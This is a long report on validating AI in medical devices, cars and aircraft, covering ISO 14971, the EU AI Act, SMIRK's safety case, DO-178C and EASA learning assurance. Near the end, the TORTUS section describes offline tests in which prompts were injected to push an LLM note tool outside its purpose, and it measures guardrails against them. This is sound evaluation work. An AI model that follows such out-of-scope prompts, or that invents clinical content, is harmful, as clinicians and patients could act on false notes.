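1. **Analyse the risks.** The manufacturer identifies the intended use, foreseeable misuse and hazards, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.
2. **Evaluate them.** It compares each risk with criteria that it set beforehand.
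3. **Control them.** It changes the design where it can, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings and training last.
4. **Judge what remains.** It weighs the overall remaining risk against the benefits.
5. **Review the work.** It checks before release that staff carried out the risk management plan.
6. **Learn from use.** It collects information from production and use, and revises the analysis.

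ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. Manufacturers often estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that a hazardous situation occurs by the probability that it then leads to harm.

In the earlier example of a cancer-detection tool, one cancer in 100 went undetected when clinicians checked the output carefully, and three in 100 once they became less careful. If delayed diagnosis seriously harms one in ten of those patients, the risk of serious harm rises from one in 1,000 patients with cancer to three in 1,000. The effectiveness of human oversight can therefore be the least certain estimate in the risk file, and the manufacturer needs evidence for it.

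BS/AAMI 34971 is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The FDA's draft names an American version, AAMI CR34971. The guide keeps the ISO 14971 process but describes hazards that a team used to ordinary software might overlook, including unsuitable data, bias, too much trust in the output and models that change after release. For the glucose model, a team might ask whether any training readings came from pregnant women, whose insulin needs can change quickly.

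Like the general frameworks, neither document specifies how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 leaves that decision to the manufacturer, within the limits of the law.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to treat missing or confusing information as a source of risk in itself. For example, a label stating that a tool performs poorly on one type of tumour does not control that risk if the radiologist never sees the label.

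### The EU's device regulation and AI Act

As of December 2026, the main EU law for AI devices is the MDR, which has applied since May 2021. The AI Act will add requirements for "high-risk" systems, covering data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An AI device will count as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or above and therefore needs this assessment, so most AI devices of this kind will be high-risk under the Act, even those the MDR classes as medium-risk.

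| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Further duties, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 August 2027 in the original Act | High-risk requirements for medical devices |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the last of these dates, to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. A manufacturer planning a 2027 launch should check the current text of the Act before setting its schedule.

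The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements during the MDR assessment, so manufacturers won't need two separate approvals and can keep a single set of technical documents. A change that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment will not trigger a new assessment under the AI Act, much as with a change control plan in the US, but the MDR still has its own rules on changes.

Several exemptions matter in practice:

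- Class I software that needs no notified body will not be high-risk by this route.
- Devices already on sale when the high-risk rules start will not have to meet them until their design changes significantly.
- The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, but testing in real-world conditions does not get this exemption.
- Some software that was in Class I under the EU's older directive can stay on the market until 31 December 2028 while its maker obtains a certificate for a higher class. The maker must have met application deadlines in 2024 and must not change the design or purpose significantly.

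The second exemption could lead a company with an old model to delay a useful redesign, because the new version would have to meet the AI Act.

The Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, and device law would cover most of the same risks instead.

### The UK after the National Commission

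Great Britain still uses the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern machine learning. Manufacturers must document that their product meets the "essential requirements" for its intended use. MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* treats bias, and whether performance carries over to new settings, as part of these requirements. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so a manufacturer that has one may not need separate British approval.

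The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its report on 10 September 2026. One of its concerns was that manufacturers declare many AI products to be Class I themselves, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

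- staged authorisation, similar to a learner driver's L-plates, in which new models start under close supervision and earn wider use;
- monitoring throughout a device's working life;
- safety information about each device that the public can search;
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% considered its clinical evidence requirements insufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figures may not reflect opinion across the health service.

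The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records, but this did not change the law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) sets out the next steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing device changes by December 2026. It will consult in 2027 on what counts as an AI device and how to classify it, and will study monitoring in the third phase of the AI Airlock. Until new rules follow, a supplier must meet the 2002 regulations and should not build a business plan around the L-plate route.

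### The ladder of clinical evidence

Researchers can test a medical AI product in stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Runs the model on stored cases that developers have not seen | Whether it works on cases it did not learn from |
| External test | Repeats the test with cases from other hospitals | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or records |
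| Silent running | Runs it on current patients but hides the output from staff | Missing or late data, and the real number of alerts |
| Early live evaluation | Lets a small group of clinicians use it under close supervision | How people understand, ignore or misuse it |
| Randomised trial | Assigns patients, clinicians or hospitals by chance to care with or without it | Whether it changes care or patients' health |

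A model can perform much worse in an external test than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a model that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

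Silent running can expose timing problems that a retrospective test misses. A hospital's database might record a blood test at 9:00, when a nurse took the sample, although the result arrived at 11:00. In a retrospective test, the model gets the result two hours early. On live data, it has to wait for the result, and its warning may come after the doctor has started treatment.

Early live evaluation tests a system with the staff who will use it and in the building where they work. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses in Thailand use a Google system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because some clinics could not darken the room, a problem that a test on clear stored images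 would have missed. Some patients then faced a trip to a specialist that they might not have needed.

DECIDE-AI is a 2022 guideline for reporting these early live studies. Its 17 AI-specific items include user errors and how people interacted with the tool. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, including the model's version and how the researchers handled poor-quality inputs. Both help readers judge a study, but a study can report every item and still be badly designed.

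A randomised trial can show the effect of an AI tool. Sweden's MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software selected which mammograms needed two readers, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. In the main results, published in 2026, the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than the trial's agreed margin.

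Even a good trial may end before people's habits change. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but hospitals still have reason to check how well staff work when the tool is off.

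### What evidence authorised devices had

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised over a thousand AI devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Most of the published evidence for such devices comes from the weakest types of study.

Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. The summaries described only retrospective studies for 126 of them. None of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk had a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start of the research.

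*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025), a later and larger review covering 903 devices, found only a little more evidence. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the devices. Just 41 of these studies were prospective and 12 were randomised, and fewer than a third gave results by sex.

Both reviews depend on public summaries, which can omit studies that the FDA saw. The reviews therefore show how little a hospital can find out before buying a device, but give only a rough idea of what the manufacturers did.

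Recalls offer some evidence of how devices perform after authorisation. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls.

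Companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways, so better studies might not have prevented the recalls. A US recall can also be a software correction that leaves the product in use. The other 890 devices had no recalls, but that doesn't show they work well, because many were new and a recall requires someone to notice the fault. A tool that misses slightly more cancers at one hospital than another could go unnoticed for years.

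There is less evidence on how authorised products perform outside the settings where they were developed. Wu and colleagues trained their own models to detect collapsed lungs, a task for which the FDA had authorised several products, and found that the models did worse at hospitals that hadn't supplied the training data. Vigeant, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide*, cite research suggesting that FDA-cleared products may also lose accuracy in new settings. Few hospitals publish such comparisons, so nobody knows how common the problem is.

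### When a full trial is warranted

Requiring a randomised trial for every device would be slow and expensive. If a sepsis tool reduced mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating a sensitivity near 95% to within two percentage points takes only about 460 patients with the target disease. The product may also change during the trial. Women joined the MASAI trial in 2021 and 2022, and its main results came out more than three years later.

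Delaying a tool that works can also harm patients. The Commission's chair, Denniston, points out in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that people do not try to live in "absolute safety". An FDA (2026) discussion paper on generative AI devices has prompted a similar debate in the US. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, and setting expectations for evidence accordingly. The Chamber represents device makers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but both criteria are sensible.

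A well-designed study without randomisation can be enough. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, enrolling 900 patients at ten US primary care sites. The system found 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Doctors already knew that treating this disease can save sight, so the main uncertainties were whether the system could find it in ordinary clinics, which the study answered, and whether patients would then get treatment.

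Software that is accurate on stored images may not help patients, which is the case against relying on retrospective data. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, largely because it could mark cancers on past images. Such software was in routine use across the US by the time *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with it and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

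Lehman and colleagues did not randomise the readings, and they studied much older software than MASAI did. But tests on stored images, taken alone, gave good reason in 1998 to expect a benefit. The results differed partly because of the software, and perhaps also because the Swedish programme changed how radiologists worked.

A retrospective test at several outside hospitals, followed by silent running, is probably enough for software that measures the size of a heart chamber on a scan, because doctors already use that measurement and can check it. A trial is much easier to justify when a tool removes a human reader, recommends treatment or finds disease so early that treating it might do more harm than good. In those cases, nobody can work out the effect on patients from accuracy alone.

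Staged authorisation could provide some of the missing evidence while patients start to benefit, but only if the first stage is large enough. By the 3/*p* rule, 300 supervised patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 1%. Before the first stage begins, the regulator should set the number of patients and the results that would end the trial period early.

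## Validating AI in road vehicles and aircraft

Carmakers use several safety standards for an AI-enabled vehicle, each covering a different way the vehicle could hurt someone. Aircraft software has one main standard, DO-178C, but it does not suit learned behaviour, and the aviation industry's standard for machine learning is still a draft.

### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

A self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h just after sunset could hit a man carrying a ladder across the road if its pedestrian detector does not report him. The four main standards each cover a different part of this problem.

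| Standard | Scope | What the team has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Whether a loose camera cable or a programming error could hide the man, and whether the car would notice the fault and respond safely |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken, including foreseeable misuse | Whether dim light or the outline of a ladder can defeat a working detector, and how often the car will meet such conditions |
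| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements, their data and their monitoring | Whether the training and test data included people carrying large objects at dusk |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | Whether the safety case covers people like this man, and how the company would find out if its argument were wrong |

Under ISO 21448, also known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), the development team first tests the car in known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, the team changes the function, for example by limiting the car's speed after dark. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so the team has to deal with those separately.

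ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 because the two older standards did not deal fully with AI. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Under UL 4600, the developer works through a long list of topics, argues that the product is acceptably safe, and has an independent assessor check the case. The standard does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests.

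*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/TS 5083, which brings the ISO standards together for cars that drive themselves at least some of the time. The paper also notes that validated standards are lacking for "end-to-end" systems, in which AI handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. A car with such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector, so a requirement like "find pedestrians within 80 metres" has no obvious component to apply to.

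### SMIRK's requirements and data

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that a Swedish group of companies and researchers built to demonstrate a complete safety case. It runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues used ISO 21448 to analyse the whole system and AMLAS to build the safety case for the ML component. SMIRK assists a driver, so UL 4600 does not cover it.

The operating context is deliberately simple: a country road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The system works in four steps:

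1. Radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A "safety cage" checks the result. It contains a second network, the anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike those in its training data, and some simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
4. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

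The team generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It used eight human figures and kept each one in a single dataset. Developers trained the model on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model verified it.

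### Test results that need a second look

The verification set contained 208,884 images. The table compares the main results with the team's original requirements. The second requirement applies within 50 metres, and the other three apply within 80 metres.

| Measure | Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
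| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but they check the last row against a limit of 3% instead of the 1% in the written requirement. By the written limits, neither version passes all four tests. The detector alone produces too many false detections, and adding the anomaly detector causes too many runs of misses.

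The anomaly detector also affects some pedestrians far more than others. It adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them are images of the road worker. He appears in roughly 29,000 images within that range, so SMIRK misses him in about 9% of them. This does not break the 7% limit, which applies to all pedestrians together, but SMIRK must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK missed them in under 1% of images within 50 metres.

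SMIRK keeps ignoring an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so one mistaken rejection caused by a bad image could stop the car from braking for a road worker at all. The car did brake for him in all four of the main system tests in which he appeared, but four tests are far too few to rule out this failure.

For those system tests, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake for the simple shapes in any of the 13 scenarios designed to provoke unnecessary braking.

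In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The car and pedestrian would have met after about a second, and hard braking should have reduced the speed much more in that time. A reviewer should ask whether the brakes responded late or the simulator recorded the wrong speed.

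### What the SMIRK team found difficult

The simulator made it easy to create pedestrians but hard to create a realistic variety of other things. A camera on a real road also records animals, shadows and litter, whereas SMIRK's simulated world contains only what someone has added. The successful tests with cones and cubes therefore provide little evidence that a real car would not brake for a plastic bag.

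The team made several attempts at the anomaly detector. When the detector received the whole image, the background overwhelmed the differences between people and shapes, so the team gave it only the area around each detected object. It still could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, and the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

People on the project also found "false positive" confusing. If the detector draws a box around only part of a pedestrian, testers can count the result as a false positive even though the car should brake. Borg and colleagues therefore use "ghost braking" for unnecessary braking and keep "false positive" for scoring the model.

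The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability. The project therefore removed most of the records of which partner had contributed what so that the work could go ahead. Borg and colleagues accept this as a weakness. A commercial safety case would need those records, because a reviewer has to know who did the work and whether the people who checked it were independent.

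AMLAS requires 34 documents and other items of evidence, and the resulting safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road. However, the team was able to apply AMLAS and ISO 21448 after building a prototype, which is encouraging for companies that start safety work late.

### How integrity levels work in cars

An integrity level sets how rigorous development must be, given the harm a failure could cause. ISO 26262 has four, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, based on how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). The standard assigns levels using a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B and 7 gives ASIL A. Lower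 totals require only ordinary quality management.

Borg and colleagues rated the severity and controllability of SMIRK's two hazards in words. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but ghost braking is much harder for the driver to control. If exposure is E4 for both, adding severity, exposure and controllability might give 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B, for a missed pedestrian and 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, or ASIL C, for ghost braking. The less severe hazard can therefore require stricter safety work.

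The rating depends heavily on whether a driver is ready to take over. If nobody is, controllability for the missed pedestrian becomes C3 and the total rises to 10, which is ASIL D. A supplier that sells the same detector for driver assistance and for robotaxis therefore cannot assume that one set of evidence will be enough for both.

### Why aircraft software needs tracing

Software does not wear out, so its failures usually come from mistakes in requirements, design or code. Since testing alone would take far too long to show that such mistakes are rare enough, certification relies largely on evidence about how engineers developed and checked the software.

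Tracing tests to requirements makes code coverage useful as evidence. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. An authority can use this method to look for unintended behaviour without trying every possible flight.

DO-178C has five levels, which engineers assign according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft.

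| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every decision, with each condition shown to affect the result independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

A neural network can pass a code coverage test too easily. Most of its code consists of loops that multiply and add numbers, so processing one picture of a runway can run nearly all of it. Full coverage would show that the arithmetic code works but reveal almost nothing about whether the network can recognise a runway in fog. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI, as a first step towards a new standard.

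### Can a neural network have an integrity level?

Engineers can argue that the hazard determines a trained function's assurance level. If failing to detect another aircraft could cause a crash, the detection function needs the same rigour whether someone programmed it or trained it. Much of the surrounding technology can also meet conventional standards. The compiler for a chip that runs neural networks, for example, has to preserve what the model computes, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) takes account of DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, in developing one.

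The objection is that a level can describe careful work on the code without giving much information about the learned behaviour. Developers could follow every procedure for Level A and still have a detector that misses one pedestrian in 50. ASILs have a similar gap because they belong to ISO 26262, which covers faults. A detector that overlooks a man with a ladder may be working as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers that case but does not assign ASILs.

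The objection seems right for a network on its own. A label such as "ASIL D neural network" could mean that the chip and code meet ASIL D, or that the network makes dangerous mistakes extremely rarely. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, so a buyer should ask which is meant.

Researchers have so far tried to certify networks mainly at the less critical levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work on a runway sign classifier, which its developers first designed for Level D. They then aimed for Level C by using two different networks to check each other. This helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, and both might misread a sign covered in snow.

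### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's answer to the tracing problem is learning assurance, a planned set of steps for finding and correcting errors in the way a model learns. The applicant must show that the model performs well enough, generalises to data it has not seen and copes with variations in its input. EASA set out the process in its concept papers. In outline, the applicant has to:

1. define the requirements and the conditions in which the model will operate;
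2. collect, label and check the data;
3. plan the learning process and train the model;
4. verify the trained model on separate data;
5. convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware;
6. verify the converted model, then the system that contains it;
7. check that all the requirements have evidence and that the data and learning steps were sound.

Engineers draw the development process for AI as a W, instead of the V they use for ordinary software. The first V ends with a verified model, and the second covers its implementation on the aircraft. The applicant has to verify the model twice because one that passes on a developer's computer can behave differently after it is converted to run on the aircraft.

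Learning assurance is similar to AMLAS from stage 2 onwards. The main difference is that the AMLAS safety case is for whoever decides on deployment, while the evidence from learning assurance is for an authority that can refuse to certify the aircraft.

#### Levels of AI

EASA also classifies AI applications into levels by what people still do, and it described these levels to Asia-Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026). The examples below are invented.

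| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing with a user or influencing decisions | Software that sorts engine readings for storage |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A display that points out nearby aircraft |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that steers around other aircraft while the pilot watches |
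| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone that avoids traffic by itself |

These levels do not measure harm, though they are easy to confuse with integrity levels, which do. A Level 1 display that pilots rely on when flying through cloud could be far more dangerous than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin lights. The applicant needs to know both the severity of a failure and the AI level, which affects the evidence about human oversight.

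EASA wants the assurance effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the AI. It applies the same principle to AI tools that engineers use on the ground. A tool that suggests inspection points may not need formal qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it does need qualification if a maintenance company skips inspections because of its output.

### Where the aviation rules stand

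None of the new European material amounts to a finished set of rules for machine learning in aircraft.

| Document | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024, with guidance for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, with Level 3 and more kinds of AI |
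| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 is guidance, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

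Applicants do not have to wait for all this, because EASA can set special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the existing rules do not fully cover. According to EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0, certification projects were already using the first two concept papers in this way. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois identifies runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection as likely early uses. Both are sensible places to start because pilots can still act on their own judgement.

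ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American names for the same standard, which EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together. The standard reuses as much of DO-178C and DO-254 as possible and adds the W-shaped process. Regulators will probably accept it as a means of compliance, so a company that follows it would satisfy the corresponding rules.

The ED-324 standard is behind schedule. *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) reports that EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE plans to add reports on example uses and reinforcement learning in June 2027. A company starting a project now can work from the draft, but it should allow time for changes and agree its approach with the authority before collecting expensive data.

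The US has moved more slowly towards rules specific to AI. AIN's *FAA issues first artificial intelligence roadmap* (2024) describes the approach of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which recommends starting with lower-risk uses, matching rigour to risk and relying on industry standards. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters because a model that keeps learning could soon differ from the version engineers tested, so the evidence for that version may no longer apply to the one in the aircraft.

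On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still recommended developing new standards and certification processes for AI. US applicants will therefore probably have to reach agreement with the FAA on much of their evidence case by case, at least until ARP6983 is published.

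### A wildfire alert from orbit

The best-known aerospace safety case written with AMLAS is for a satellite. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi, Donnell et al., 2023) applies all six stages to a model that detects fires in images of the Earth. Running the model on board avoids sending every image to the ground, and a group of small satellites can pass over each area more often than one large satellite. According to the University of York's *Practical guidance*, the satellite alerts the emergency services when it detects an active fire.

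Paterson and colleagues summarise the two hazards as missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. A missed fire has time to spread before anyone responds. A false alert can send crews to the wrong place when people need them elsewhere, and too many false alerts could lead the emergency services to ignore the system.

Hawkins and colleagues also consider a real fire reported in the wrong location. This error can cause both kinds of harm at once, because the crew goes somewhere with no fire while the real one keeps burning. The requirements therefore must limit position error as well as missed and false detections.

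False alerts are hard to control because fires are rare. Suppose the satellites examine a million small areas a day and ten of them contain a new fire. If the model wrongly reports a fire in one in 1,000 clear areas, it will send about 1,000 false alerts a day and at most ten true ones. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the model would probably miss more small fires, which are the ones crews can put out most easily. A second check, such as another satellite pass or a call to a local fire station, might remove many false alerts but would use up some of the time the satellite saves.

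Hawkins led the development of AMLAS, so the wildfire case shows how the method's creators intend people to use it. SMIRK is a better test of whether others can follow the method, although its team invited the creators to run a workshop. Because the SMIRK team published its requirements, data and results, outsiders can find problems in the case, including the change from a 1% limit to 3%.

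## Validating a system built on another company's general-purpose model

Many new clinical and industrial products contain a large language model (LLM), which learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. Usually, another company has trained the model. A firm that builds a discharge-summary tool on an LLM writes the instructions (the prompt), chooses which patient notes to send and designs the screen. The firm cannot inspect the model's training data or design, and the provider may later change or withdraw the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that this undermines the basic assumption in older safety cases that engineers can freeze the configuration they assured.

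### Which steps fail

The first two stages of AMLAS still mostly apply, because the hazards of a discharge summary do not depend on who trained the model. AMLAS becomes harder to apply from stage 3 onward.

| AMLAS stage | What the supplier cannot do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Data | Show that the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, or that they exclude the test cases | Apply the same four properties to its own test data, and keep those data private |
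| 4. Learning | Explain how the provider designed and trained the model | Log its own choices of model, prompt and settings, and the options it rejected |
| 5. Verification | Score every output against a single correct answer | Define the errors that matter and count them |
| 6. Deployment | Assume that the model in use is still the one it tested | Record the version behind each output and repeat the tests after a change |

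Fixed output metrics fail because two good summaries of the same hospital stay may share few sentences. LLM output is also usually partly random, so the same notes can produce a complete summary in one run and an incomplete one in the next. If a tool omits a certain fact in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 60% chance. Testers therefore need to run each case several times, but they should not count the repeats as extra patients.

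Paterson and colleagues exclude LLMs from AMLAS, and BS 30440 assumes that suppliers can obtain the model's design information. Sujan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a supplier using a generic LLM might be unable to obtain this information, and would then need "an assurance wrapper around the generic model" to comply. They added that the standard did not yet address such wrappers. The 2023 edition is still current.

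Sujan and colleagues did not define "wrapper". A reasonable interpretation is that it means the controls, tests and monitoring that a supplier can build around a model without seeing inside it. Since the standard has no clauses for this, a supplier should ask an auditor what evidence they would accept before paying for an audit.

### Three products in the AI Airlock

Three of the seven products in the AI Airlock programme, run by the UK regulator MHRA, used LLMs. Their developers wrote the accounts in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), and these accounts are not official guidance.

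#### TORTUS

TORTUS uses an LLM to turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Its developers wanted to know how often the LLM went beyond documentation by adding something that could influence care. They split each note into short pieces and looked for any without support in the transcript or in what the clinician had typed. A second LLM judged whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If even one could, the whole note counted as out of scope.

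The developers tested two safeguards. The Shell removes or rewrites unsupported text, and the Context Guardrail blocks typed requests for things outside the product's purpose, such as a treatment plan. The developers ran real consultations through the system in the background, without affecting the notes clinicians received.

| Safeguards in use | Notes out of scope | Text without support |
|---|---|---|
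| None | 39% | 3.0% |
| Context Guardrail only | 30% | 2.9% |
| Shell only | 17% | 1.0% |
| Both | 20% | 1.1% |

The Shell had a clear effect, but the Context Guardrail had no statistically significant effect. The guardrail had worked in offline tests, in which the developers added a prompt to every case to try to make the tool act outside its intended purpose. In those tests, the two safeguards together reduced out-of-scope notes from 56% to 10%. Real clinicians rarely type such prompts, so the offline tests mostly measured protection against an uncommon kind of misuse.

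The 39% overstates how often the tool tried to diagnose patients, because the judge's question about "any other" decision was very broad. One of the flagged pieces was invented advice to seek help if symptoms got worse. Without safeguards, 3.0% of the text was unsupported and 2.9% was out of scope. These figures come from samples of different sizes, but they suggest that the judge flagged almost everything the LLM had made up. The measure is therefore closer to a general rate of invented text than to a rate of how often the product behaves like a diagnostic device.

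Invented text is still a safety problem, and the share of text affected can understate it. If each of a note's 20 pieces has an independent 1.1% chance of being unsupported, about one note in five contains at least one unsupported piece.

The developers excluded omissions from the study, so a note that invents nothing but leaves out a drug allergy would score perfectly on both measures.

#### Numan's weight-management assistant

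Nu is a chat assistant that gives lifestyle advice to people in a weight-loss programme. Numan took four possible versions of Nu to the workshop that MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* dates to 5 February 2026. The simplest gave general advice, and the most advanced remembered earlier conversations and used blood test results. Numan did not test a live product in the Airlock.

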